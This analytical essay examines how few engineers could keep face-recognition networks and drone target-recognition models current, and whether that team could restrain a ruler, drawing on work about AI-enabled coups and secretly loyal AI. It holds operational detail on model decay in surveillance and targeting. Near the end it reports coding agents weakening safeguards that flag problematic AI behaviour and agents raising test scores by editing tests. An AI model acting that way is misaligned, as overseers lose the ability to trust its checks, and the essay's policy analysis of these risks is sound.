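# How small a trusted machine-learning team could keep coercive perception systems current, and whether it would be a check on power

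## What these systems are and why the people who retrain them matter

A coercive perception system combines cameras or other sensors with trained models to help police or soldiers find people or targets. Examples include face-recognition cameras in a city and target-recognition software on military drones. The models lose accuracy as the world changes, so engineers have to keep correcting them. Software now does part of that work, and a government might eventually need only a handful of engineers to keep such a system useful. How small the group could get is mostly a technical question, but it affects the political question of whether the engineers could restrain the ruler who employs them, because a ruler can ignore a refusal from people who are easy to do without.

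### A city's cameras and an army's drones

On 16 November 2026 the Hong Kong police switched on face recognition across SmartView, a street-camera network that the city's government launched in 2024. The new functions monitor crowds, read licence plates and track suspects, according to CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026). The police also hope to find missing people faster, especially elderly people with dementia, as The Standard reported in *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026). They also cited national security in a statement to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, according to Zhao's *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (2026).

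The police plan to have 60,000 cameras by 2028. Sources differ on how many they have now. Zhao gives more than 10,000, while *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story in Noovo Info, gives more than 5,000. The police say that only a small number of trained officers may use the face search and that a supervisor has to approve each use. Those officers run searches but don't retrain anything, and the statement gives no number for the people who do.

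Democracies run the same kind of equipment. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to structures such as lampposts and compared passers-by with a watchlist. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), more than 470,000 people walked past and the police made 173 arrests, which is about one arrest for every 2,700 people.

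*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in six countries, including Moscow's Sfera, which the city introduced as a way to pay for the metro by face. By 2022 the authorities had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. People with a protest record also reported arrests just before big public holidays, when no protest had yet happened. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, describes how Russian agencies also match camera footage against the location of people's phones. The cameras in Croydon do much the same job as those in the Moscow metro, but the two places differ greatly in who goes on the watchlist and what the law lets the police do next.

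The drone example comes from Ukraine, which is fighting off an invasion rather than policing its own people, but whose defence ministry publishes figures that most armies keep secret. Its Avengers platform searches drone video for Russian equipment. The platform's dataset holds more than 5 million battlefield frames that people or software have labelled with what they show, such as tanks, artillery, infantry and Shahed attack drones. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that most of the dataset comes from DELTA, the army's battle-management system. Private firms also supply models. In *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*, Kakissis (2026) describes a Ukrainian company that made its money on pet cameras and now fits attack drones with image recognition.

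### Models, drift and retraining

A trained model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. To make one that recognizes tanks, engineers collect example images labeled with the right answers instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like. A training program then changes the values a little at a time until the function's outputs match the labels.

In face recognition, the model turns each face into a list of numbers, so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. Other software compares the list from the street camera with those for everyone on the watchlist, and raises an alert when the similarity passes a set threshold. A drone's model draws boxes around objects in a frame of video and gives each box a label ("artillery") and a score for how well the image fits the label.

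An operator can add a new person to a watchlist by uploading a photograph, without any retraining. A ruler with a working system can therefore use it against new opponents without asking an engineer for help.

Perception systems need engineers when the images they receive change. People start wearing masks, or the city buys cameras with different lenses. An army hides its vehicles under netting or builds a type that appears nowhere in the training data. The resulting loss of accuracy, called drift, occurs because the new images differ from those the model was trained on. The remedy is a retraining cycle, which runs from noticing that a model fails to putting a corrected version into use. Somebody has to gather and label new images, retrain the model on them, and test the result before it goes out to the cameras or drones.

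In war there is strong pressure to do this quickly. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly* describes a verified training dataset that grows or changes every day, and Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, reports that armed forces are looking at learning from the battlefield in close to real time. Ukraine's results suggest a possible reason. In 2025 the ministry reported that Avengers could identify about 70% of enemy equipment in video, taking 2.2 seconds per object, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?*. By August 2026 the volume of video had doubled to over 100,000 streams a month, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* still gives a detection rate of about 70%. The Russians may have changed what their equipment looks like about as fast as the Ukrainians updated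 their models, or the ministry may have just repeated a round number. We can't tell which from the published figures.

Retraining and better engineering also can't remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, calls this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A low threshold for suspicion leads the police to pull in harmless people and provoke a backlash, while a high one leads them to miss real opponents. The article is about systems that predict who will become a threat, which is harder than matching a face, but face matching has the same trade-off. If a system wrongly flagged one passer-by in a thousand, a crowd the size of Croydon's would produce 470 false alerts, well over twice the number of arrests. The engineers' leverage is therefore limited to the errors that come from drift, and a ruler who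 lost them would see an already imperfect system get worse.

### Why rulers have needed many people

Using force on a population has always taken a lot of people, and people can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security apparatus, and they can question an order or decline to carry it out. The paper also describes a slower pressure on states, which had a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights when they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers.

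In an interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, gives examples of how rulers depend on other people's cooperation. In Ghana, a military government had the guns but couldn't run the country without everyone else, and discontent was so widespread that it handed power back to a more democratic government. In the United States, a president who wanted the army's help in overturning the constitution would have to ask soldiers who are loyal to it and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. That expectation matters as much as the loyalty, because refusing is far less frightening when you think the person next to you will also refuse.

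*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the fullest argument that AI could remove this dependence. It names three risk factors, and each involves the people who maintain a perception system.

In an AI workforce with a singular loyalty, a leader replaces officials, soldiers or engineers with AI systems that answer to that leader alone. This removes staff who can refuse orders or blow the whistle. Maintenance engineers would probably be among the last replaced, because the AI systems need maintenance.

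Another is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but actually serves someone else. Davidson and colleagues thought in April 2025 that building this into a prominent system would take so much technical work that somebody would notice. Engineers who retrain models are among the people who might notice, so concealment becomes easier each time one of them leaves or is replaced by automation.

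The remaining factor is exclusive access, where a few people keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves. Once AI can do AI research, human researchers may lose both their roles and their access to these capabilities, which could leave only senior leaders in control. A shrinking maintenance team concentrates control in the same way, on a smaller scale.

Davidson and colleagues write about AI that surpasses top human experts, and they say that all three factors need far more capable systems than existed in April 2025. A face-recognition network does not need to be that capable. Sania and colleagues conclude from their six cases that AI can support authoritarian practices without highly capable models. The question about maintenance staff therefore comes up earlier than the one about robot armies, and with much simpler systems.

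*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in human terms, which is an objection to this whole line of thought. AI agents lack the psychology through which rulers motivate and punish people, and they could end up undermining the regime that deployed them. This objection applies poorly to a face matcher, which makes no decisions of its own and works for whoever controls it, but better to the AI agents that would take over the retraining. A ruler who can't be sure of those agents will want trusted humans watching them, so the team would shrink less than the amount of automated work suggests.

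A second objection is that finding people is only part of coercion. Police officers made the arrests in Croydon, and the Hong Kong police say that a human will review whatever the system flags. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, argues that AI surveillance can reduce the Chinese Communist Party's reliance on human police, which is a weaker claim than that it can eliminate that reliance. As long as thousands of police officers are still needed, their refusal would matter more than that of a few engineers.

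That seems right for cities today. It is less convincing where people do little to check a detection before it is acted on. Lavender, an Israeli military system that recommended people in Gaza as targets, formally had analysts check its output. Sania and colleagues cite investigative reports that the analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target and confirmed only that the person was male, although the system had an error rate of 10%. Drones may reduce the human role further, since models trained on Avengers data already support more autonomous flight. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether military AI can leave room for that sort of disobedience. When the people using a system have less room to refuse, more depends on the people who keep its models working.

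Some AI developers already count on such people. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a post from inside an AI company about its government contract, lists the presence of the company's own engineers among the safeguards. But those engineers are paid by a company that can stop serving its customer, whereas a ruler's in-house team would work for the ruler.

### Two questions, and two kinds of owner

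The residual team is the people still needed to run retraining cycles after everything that can be automated has been. How small could this team be, and how closely would the owner have to vet its members, meaning check their background and reliability before giving them access? The team's size depends on the automated share, the fraction of the human hours in each step that software now does. It also depends on the coverage floor, the smallest number of people who can staff the essential roles at all hours, however little work there is.

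The other question is whether the team would be a check, meaning able in practice to stop or limit what a ruler does, or whether the ruler could capture it through pay, fear, selection or shared interest. Much of the answer depends on the grace period, which is how long the system stays useful after retraining stops, and the replacement time, which is how long the owner needs to restore retraining with other people, suppliers or software. If a city's cameras would stay useful for a year and the government could hire new engineers in a month, a walkout would achieve very little.

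The answers differ for a regime that already holds the state and a faction that wants to take it. In his AXRP interview, Davidson distinguishes executive coups, in which a sitting head of state gradually removes the checks on his own power, as in Venezuela, from military coups, in which officers seize power abruptly. A sitting ruler already employs the engineers and has the camera feeds, data and suppliers, so he only has to keep them.

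A faction would have to take over that team or build a copy of it, and it would need more than people. Livingstone reports that the British companies Ukraine is letting into Avengers work inside a secure perimeter and can't download the dataset. An engineer who defected from an arrangement like that would bring skill but no data. But a faction may not need retraining at first, because coups can be over in days and a model that works when one starts will mostly still work a few days later. Control of the running system probably matters more to the plotters during the seizure itself, and the engineers become important once the plotters have to hold on to power.

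No published study appears to have measured the smallest team that could keep such a system current. This is not surprising, because little is public about the stages where a retraining team does most of its work. Sania and colleagues mapped their six systems through ten stages, from first idea to current state, and found the least public information on design, development and testing. Any estimate has to rely on partial evidence: measurements of how fast models decay, descriptions of the jobs involved, and headcounts from organisations that run something comparable.

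## How fast the models go stale without retraining

The faster the models lose accuracy, the more often a residual team has to act and the more its absence would hurt. An assessor needs to know how often the owner requires a corrected model and how long the old one would stay useful without correction. An uncorrected model would probably stay useful for weeks in a war drone and for years in a street camera that matches faces.

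### Drift with and without an opponent

Some drift is unintentional, as when fog, snow or darkness changes what a camera records. The U.S. Navy's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments* describes a similar problem with software that finds objects on a bare, uniform seabed but does worse in coastal waters full of marine life.

Other drift is deliberate. Both armies in Ukraine camouflaged real vehicles and set out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers events up to about the end of 2024.

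The distinction matters for staffing because natural drift tends to run out. One winter looks much like the next, so a full year of labelled footage covers most weather conditions. The labelling rules of Ukraine's Avengers team take account of the season, which makes it easier to check that the data includes every season. An opponent's adaptation doesn't run out in this way, since each correction to the model gives the opponent a reason to change something again. The Avengers team also keeps a separate set of test images in which tanks appear in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and beneath anti-drone nets, but those images test a model only against tricks the team already knows about.

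New cameras are a third source of drift, but the owner controls when they are installed. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on the tests run by the US standards agency NIST, Grother (2026) explains that face matching works within a "capture envelope" of acceptable pose, lighting, sharpness and resolution. A badly chosen camera that captures faces outside this envelope can cause false alarms as well as misses. When a face is only 32 by 24 pixels, for example, the software can give two different people a high similarity score. A ruler who had lost the engineers could delay buying new cameras for a while, but this would be harder in a city in the middle of a large camera expansion, as Hong Kong is.

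### What armies have reported

Zvook is a Ukrainian network of microphones that listens for drones and cruise missiles flying too low for radar. Its models first separate possible threats from sounds such as cars and birds, then identify the kind of aircraft. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train on, according to CSIS. It then updates the software on all the stations remotely.

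That week is mostly due to the wait for data. The Russians have to fly the new drones past the microphones before anyone can record them, and hiring more engineers wouldn't make that happen sooner. The network may still detect the new type in the meantime, because the first stage could flag a drone with a familiar kind of engine as a threat, and only the second stage would have trouble with it.

The Avengers team's models went stale more abruptly. In early 2022 the team, then volunteers, trained models on fixed roadside camera footage of Russian columns driving along Ukrainian highways. When the Russians retreated from the north, the columns stopped, and CSIS reports that both the footage and the models became less useful, though it gives no accuracy figure. The models may still have spotted tanks on roads as well as before, but few tanks were left there. The footage that now mattered came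 from drones, which filmed from changing angles and heights, so vehicles appeared at many different sizes. Testing the old models only on roadside footage would not have revealed the problem.

The team later moved to many small models, each for one kind of footage, because these were more accurate than one large model. A narrow model probably goes stale sooner, since a new drone or camera can produce footage unlike its training data, but it is also quicker to retrain.

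The Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for finding and selecting targets, is a milder case. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it across different conditions. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the algorithm "still worked" in the meantime, but gives no figure for the loss. The developers worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback, but the army timed these to match its regular exercises, so they don't measure how long a model lasts.

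Moving to new terrain can lower a model's accuracy more than a change in the weather. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of reporting by Bloomberg, says that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, against 84% for human analysts. It also says that Maven's success rate fell outside deserts because its training data came largely from them. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system has improved dramatically since 2023–24, so these figures are out of date. But any army that trained its models in one country and fought in another would face the same problem with unfamiliar terrain.

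### Months to days in Project AMMO

The US Navy has published more about update times than most armed forces have. Its Project AMMO keeps current the models that underwater drones use to recognise mines. A navy official quoted by Latent AI, one of the contractors, says the project is needed because the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii and because adversaries keep changing their tactics.

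The time needed to update a model fell from six months to a few days, a result Verdict (2024) attributes to the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brought in the commercial suppliers. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* puts the cut at 97%, which would leave between five and six days. It also reports that the navy used the new tools at an exercise in the autumn of 2023.

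The contractors' own numbers vary:

- Latent AI gives both a 97% reduction and an 18-fold one on the same page. The second would leave about ten days.
- Domino Data Lab (2024), the company whose platform ties the project together, reported two weeks for retraining, down from 12 months, and another two weeks for getting the model onto the vehicles, down from six months.
- Two years later, Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026) gave six days for each step.
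- One of the company's executives told Reuters that vehicles trained on Russian mines could be ready for Iranian ones "in a week rather than a year". The navy had no immediate comment, according to Reuters' *US Navy awards $100m contract for AI-assisted minesweeping system*.

Some of the spread probably comes from counting different steps, and some from real improvement between 2024 and 2026. Companies selling the tools also have a reason to choose the most flattering comparison. The broad claim still looks sound, because every version describes a drop from many months to between a few days and a few weeks.

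All these figures measure elapsed time, so they don't show a 97% cut in labour. Domino Data Lab explains that the old delay came largely from tying software updates to hardware maintenance, which meant new software had to wait until the vehicle came back to the surface. Suppose an update used to take 180 days, of which engineers worked for 20 and waited for 160. Ending the wait would make the update nine times faster without reducing the engineers' work.

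Faster updates can increase the total work. A navy that switched from updating every six months to every six days could go from two updates a year to about sixty. If each update still took as many staff hours, the yearly workload would be about thirty times larger. Whether a faster cycle needs more or fewer people therefore depends on how much of each update can be automated.

None of these military accounts shows how a model's accuracy changes from week to week without retraining. The owner could measure this by keeping a frozen copy and regularly testing it on newly labelled footage. An outside assessor will rarely have access to such a test and may have to rely on how often the owner issues updates, which is a poor substitute. Frequent updates could mean that the models lose accuracy quickly, or just that updating has become easy. Rare updates are ambiguous too. The US Navy went six months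 or more between updates, which suggests that its old models remained somewhat useful for that long, but Verdict says the navy started the project because those models were inaccurate and slow to adapt.

### Faces change slowly

Face recognition is under much less pressure of this kind, because people can't change their faces the way an army repaints its vehicles. NIST tests how well software finds a person in a large gallery of photographs. When the person was in the gallery, one of the best algorithms, from the Japanese company NEC, missed them in 0.15% of searches, according to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). That is close to the limit for good photographs. Street cameras catch people at bad angles and in poor light, so searches using their images will miss far more.

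Ageing raises the miss rate gradually. Grother reports a test in which the software had to match border photographs taken 10 to 15 years apart, with a gallery of 1.6 million people. Misses rose slowly over those years, except among people first photographed as young teenagers, whose faces change fast. After ten years, a 2024 algorithm from the American company Clearview AI missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men in this group. It did best on people first photographed between the ages of 30 and 60. Some other companies' algorithms did much better than Clearview's.

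Grother also tested the software on himself, with his 2004 portrait among photographs of 12 million other people. When he searched with a photograph taken 14 years later, algorithms from about 2023 ranked the portrait first and gave it a high score. They did the same with a photograph in which he wore sunglasses. The test covered only one man, who was an adult throughout, but it shows how much change a modern system can tolerate.

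Ageing also differs from the drift that troubles armies, because it usually makes the photograph out of date, not the model. A clerk can fix that by uploading a newer picture. States that issue identity cards or passports collect new pictures at each renewal, so they could keep recognising their citizens as they age for a long time without retraining anything. Teenagers would be a problem mainly if the state's most recent picture of, for example, a student protester dated from early secondary school.

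A frozen model falls behind newer ones. Grother shows two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, which two algorithms from 2014 failed to match and two from 2024 and 2025 matched strongly. The French company Idemia says that its latest entry makes over 40% fewer errors on visa photographs than the one it submitted in 2025, according to ID Tech's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). If so, the 2025 version makes at least two-thirds more errors than the new one, but it would still make about as many as on the day it was installed. Grother lists the use of old algorithms as a risk and advises buyers to replace them regularly. That is good advice for a border agency, but a ruler content with last year's performance could ignore it for some time.

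Face coverings are a more serious threat to the cameras. People can start wearing them overnight, and covering part of the face takes the image outside the capture envelope. If half the people at a protest covered their faces well enough to defeat the software, the share it could identify would fall by half that day, however recently the model had been retrained. Retraining could recover some of the loss by teaching the model to rely on the eyes and forehead, but it can't recover detail the camera didn't record. A city's cameras could therefore work well for years on people going about their ordinary business and still fail at a protest, when the ruler most wanted them to work.

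### The grace period

The grace period, the time a system stays useful after retraining stops, depends on how fast accuracy falls and on the lowest accuracy the owner can accept.

A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose a system finds a share *D* of its targets on the day retraining stops. In each period a fraction *r* of the targets that still look familiar changes in appearance, and the system misses those from then on. After *t* periods it finds

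*D* × (1 − *r*)^*t*

of its targets, and the grace period ends when this falls below the lowest useful share.

Suppose a drone system starts with a recognition rate of 70%, roughly what Ukraine reports for Avengers, and each week the enemy changes the look of 10% of the equipment the system can still recognise. Suppose also that a city's cameras start by recognising 90% of the wanted people whose faces they see clearly, and each year they lose 5% of those they can still recognise because of ageing photographs, new cameras and new habits. Both rates of change are assumptions for illustration, and an assessor should replace them with measurements where possible.

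| Time since retraining stopped | Drone system, counted in weeks | City cameras, counted in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 90% |
| 4 | 46% | 73% |
| 8 | 30% | 60% |
| 12 | 20% | 49% |

If the owner needs to find at least half of the targets, the drone system can go a little over three weeks without retraining, and the cameras can go more than eleven years. The gap would remain large even if the assumptions were far off. If the cameras lost 20% a year instead of 5%, they would still meet that standard for about two and a half years. If the enemy changed only 5% of its equipment a week, the drone system would meet it for less than seven weeks.

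Real decay is less smooth than this. A new drone type arrives in a particular month, and the Avengers team's roadside models lost much of their purpose when one army withdrew. The drone figure is therefore best treated as an average over many possible sequences of events. Some would end the grace period in days, while a quiet front could extend it for months.

The eleven-year figure for the cameras is also probably too high. Cameras and servers break, and replacement cameras may produce images that the old model handles badly. A city network's grace period may therefore end when its hardware fails, so the technicians who repair it matter as well as the engineers who retrain the models.

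The owner can also stretch the grace period without retraining, for example by lowering the alert threshold, which Grother describes as the owner's policy choice, and accepting more false alarms. A police force that answers only to the ruler can lower the threshold much further than one that has to justify its arrests in court. The least accountable owners may therefore have the longest grace periods, which would limit what engineers could achieve by refusing to work.

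### Frightening people takes less accuracy than targeting them

How accurate a system must be to be useful depends on what its owner wants to do with it. Somebody who attends a protest passes many cameras, and the police need only one of them to recognise them. If each camera independently had a 20% chance of recognising a person, someone who passed ten cameras would have an 89% chance of being recognised at least once. The true figure is lower, because a hat or an old photograph that defeats one camera will often defeat the next. Even so, a network that misses most people at any given spot could identify a large share of a crowd by the end of a march.

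People also don't know the error rate. They know the cameras exist and may have heard of police detaining someone after a protest, as happened in Moscow. A person deciding whether to march has to guess how well the system works, and a wrong guess could mean prison. Staying home can be sensible even if the actual chance of being recognized is small. False matches needn't weaken this deterrent. Grother's examples include two Americans, Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks, whom police wrongly arrested after face searches. In a democracy such cases embarrass the police, but a ruler who wants people to be afraid might tolerate them.

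Fear can only partly substitute for accuracy. If thousands of people march and almost nobody hears from the police afterwards, people may conclude that the cameras don't work. If the police arrest people more or less at random, people have less reason to stay at home because it no longer protects them. To intimidate people, the police therefore need enough correct matches to keep the threat believable, but possibly far fewer than they would need to catch a particular fugitive.

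Aiming weapons usually requires a more accurate model, since each decision stands alone. A drone that locks on to a decoy is wasted, and one that locks on to a friendly vehicle could kill its own side's soldiers. Even so, weapons that usually fail can be worth using. Ukrainian drones without autonomous navigation reach their targets only about 10 to 20% of the time, according to CSIS, but the army uses them in enormous numbers because they are cheap. With autonomous navigation the rate is about 70 to 80%. An army whose models had gone completely stale could go back to flying by hand, but it would need more drones and more skilled pilots for each hit.

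How long a model stays usable also depends on how many errors its owner is willing to accept. Israel used Lavender despite its reported error rate. In the illustration above, the drone system drops below 50% after about three weeks but takes nearly twelve to reach 20%, so lowering the acceptable minimum from 50% to 20% makes the grace period almost four times as long.

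## The jobs in a retraining cycle and which still need a person

A drone model that becomes outdated within weeks needs many retraining cycles a year, so the size of the remaining team depends heavily on how much human work each cycle takes. Each cycle involves noticing that the model is failing, collecting and labelling new examples, retraining and testing the model, approving its release, distributing it, and keeping the computers running throughout. Software can now do most of the work in several of these steps, including much of the labelling, which used to take the most people. People are still hardest to replace when the right answer isn't in the data yet, for example when an enemy builds a decoy that nobody has seen before.

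### Noticing a failure and collecting examples

Teams used to find out that a model was failing when its users complained, as the soldiers using Maven did when the weather changed. Software can now monitor a model continuously by comparing incoming images with the training images and counting how many objects the model finds each day. It raises an alarm when the numbers shift.

A model's detection counts and scores often have more than one explanation. If a drone model finds half as many tanks this week as last week, the enemy may have withdrawn half its tanks or covered them with nets. Good decoys are a worse problem, because the model keeps reporting plenty of tanks with high scores and no alarm goes off.

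A person can often tell whether a model has got worse by reviewing a random sample of footage and counting the targets it missed. Suppose a model that used to find 70% of targets now finds 60%. A sample of 100 targets would only hint at the fall, because chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about five percentage points. With 300 targets, the chance variation is under three points and the fall is clear. Reviewing that many takes five hours at a minute per target. The check fails only if the disguise also fools the reviewer, in which case the evidence has to come from another source, such as a soldier who was shot at by a tank the reviewer didn't see in the video.

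Collecting examples takes little extra labour in Ukraine. Thousands of cameras and infrared sensors across the battlefield supply the images, according to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026). The army would be filming anyway, so the hours spent filming don't count as retraining work.

With more than 100,000 video streams a month, the hard part is choosing which frames to label. Teams commonly pick frames where the model's score is middling or where two models disagree. This saves a lot of labelling, but it misses any decoy that both models classify as a tank with high confidence, so a careful team also adds some frames at random.

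People outside the army have a harder time getting training data. InternetUA's *Міноборони відкрило доступ до 5 млн кадрів із поля бою* (2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, private companies could not gather a dataset as large and as good as the Avengers one. Livingstone reports that the ministry also anonymises the data and releases it after a delay, so outside companies always train on slightly older data. Some firms collect their own footage on the battlefield or take it from social media, according to CSIS. A faction without access to the army's feeds would have to do something similar.

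### Labelling

To label an image, a person finds the object, marks where it is and records what it is, in a format that the training program can read. Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* compares this to the web puzzles in which visitors click every square with a motorcycle in it. The article calls the work slow and says it takes large numbers of people to review each piece of data.

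The best-known example of the cost of labelling is Sequoia, a contract worth up to $708 million over a maximum of seven years. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government, asked companies to bid for it in September 2024. NGA (2024) describes it as the agency's largest labelling effort to date and names Maven as one program that would use the labels.

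If the agency spent the full amount evenly over seven years, it would pay about $100 million a year. That is an upper limit, and the contract also covers models that process text and automate office work, so the amount for images could be much lower. The figure also reflects the agency's 2024 estimate of what it might need, made before the latest AI models existed. Even so, a rich agency with good access to commercial software was preparing to buy labels on a very large scale for years ahead.

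Labeling time depends partly on how much the labels have to distinguish. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, told reporters that distinguishing combatants from non-combatants was among the hardest tasks in targeting. A label such as "armed man" takes more care than "person", and often more context than a single frame provides. An owner who cares little about killing the wrong people can use cruder labels, which take fewer hours to produce.

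If a person had spent one minute on each of the 5 million labelled frames in Ukraine's dataset, the labelling would have taken about 83,000 hours, or some 42 years of full-time work. The real figure could be far lower, because frames from the same video resemble each other. A person can outline a tank in one frame and let software track it through the next few hundred.

A labelling team also needs written rules, or two people will label the same picture differently. For example, they have to specify whether a burnt-out tank still counts as a tank and whether the box around a vehicle includes the net on top of it. The Avengers team's rules also cover the season. People have to write these rules and revise them when something new turns up, but a small group can do this for a very large dataset.

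Software is already very good at outlining objects in images. In 2023 Meta's Segment Anything project built a model that does this for photographs. Annotators worked with the model at first, and their time per outline fell from 34 seconds to 14 as it improved. Software then produced more than 99% of the project's 1.1 billion outlines without their help. But the outlines didn't come with names for the objects. A system can outline a vehicle perfectly without identifying whose it is or whether it is an inflatable decoy.

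Naming objects automatically is riskier, because the obvious tool is the model that needs correcting. If a team let a detector that finds 70% of targets, as Ukraine's does, label new footage on its own, it would leave 30 of every 100 targets unmarked. Training programs normally treat the unmarked parts of a frame as background, so the next model would be more likely to miss anything that looked like those 30. Each further round would make the error harder to remove.

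Software can do some of the labelling. A labelling model that runs overnight on a server can be much larger than one that has to fit on a drone. It can also use later frames to label earlier ones, such as when a vehicle drives out from under trees. People mostly need to label the material that looks unlike anything the team has labelled before.

In an invented example, 1,000 objects need labels, and a person takes a minute to label one and ten seconds to check one. On familiar footage, software labels 800 with high confidence, and people check a tenth of those and label the other 200 by hand. The work takes about 213 minutes instead of 1,000, so the automated share is 79%. If the enemy has repainted everything and software can confidently label only 200, the same procedure takes about 803 minutes and the automated share drops to 20%. Software therefore saves the least labour when drift is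 worst, so an average taken over quiet months will underestimate how large the team needs to be.

Face recognition needs much less of this work. The label on a photograph is the identity of the person in it, and a state that takes a new picture whenever it renews an identity card gets that label from its own records. Clerks make mistakes and some people hold false papers, but software can flag most of the photographs that don't match the recorded identity. Police forces also usually buy their face matcher from a company that has already trained it. Unlike an army's drones, a city's cameras could therefore run for years with hardly any labelling staff.

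### Training, and what AI agents can do

Training was mostly automatic long before the current AI models. An engineer prepares the data, chooses settings, starts the program and watches for crashes or for signs that accuracy has stopped improving. The models are often small. According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies keep both models and datasets small so that the models fit on cheap chips, and many start from free, publicly available vision models. A team that retrains the same small model every week can reuse nearly all of last week's code.

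AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, now do a good part of the rest. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation nonprofit METR tested public models on tasks that people had also completed, and rated each task by how long the people took. In METR's original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. The new results show continued exponential gains in some abilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

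Agents' results in everyday work are uneven too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise may not all come from better agents (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at an 80% success rate, projections from benchmark scores give task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal data does. Retraining a detector is more repetitive than OpenAI's research, so agents would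 probably do better at it than the company's averages suggest.

A success rate is not the same as an automated share, because somebody has to find out which attempts failed. Suppose an agent succeeds at a fraction *p* of tasks, a person spends a fraction *c* of the original time checking each result, and people redo the failures by hand. The automated share is then

*p* − *c*.

If checking takes 10% of the original time, OpenAI's figures give an automated share of 69% for monitoring training runs and 15% for serving code. If checking the serving code took 25% of the original time, the agent would save nothing. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that people who use agents every day think agents replace a large minority of a team.

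### Testing and approval

A person has to decide which images make a good test set, but software can then run a new model on them in minutes and compare its score with the old model's. The Avengers team keeps its test images separate from its training data. If it shuffled all its video frames and set aside a tenth for testing, nearly every test frame would have an almost identical neighbour in the training data, and the model would score very well on the test but fail on a new stretch of front.

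The test labels also have to come from a source other than the model being tested. Suppose the model mistakes a type of inflatable decoy for a tank, and the team uses the same model to label the test images. The test would count those mistakes as correct answers. A person has to label at least some of the images, or find a record of what they show, such as video of what happened when a drone hit the object.

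Someone had to think of including the disguises in the Avengers test set. METR's finding about AI-designed tests suggests that agents are still poor at thinking up such tests, although tests of AI research skills are very different from tests of camouflage.

Image tests can't show whether a drone hits its target, so armies also test in the field. At Ukraine's Iron Range, manufacturers try out new equipment alongside military experts. UNITED24 Media reports that the range ran more than 550 tests of many kinds of defence technology in its first year. Field tests still need people to set up targets and recover equipment, but an army in a hurry can skip them for a minor update and test it in combat instead.

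Approving a release takes few hours, and the owner decides whether a person does it at all. The NGA has been trying to make approval stricter. In 2024 it began a trial scheme to accredit vision models based on how a program develops and tests them, and it started a course for developers that ends with a signed pledge to use AI responsibly. A ruler who wanted speed could replace all of this with automatic release of any new model that scores higher on a test than the old one.

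That rule would be dangerous if AI agents did the retraining. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent told to raise a test score and allowed to edit the test could raise the score without improving the model. A sensible owner would therefore have people control the test images and give the final approval, even if the approval took ten minutes a week.

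### Distribution and repairs

Sending out a new model is easy when the devices are online, as Zvook's listening stations are. A city that matches faces on central servers only has to replace the model there. The main danger is that a bad update reaches the whole system at once. Engineers limit this risk by releasing the update to a few devices first and keeping the old version ready to restore, and software can manage both.

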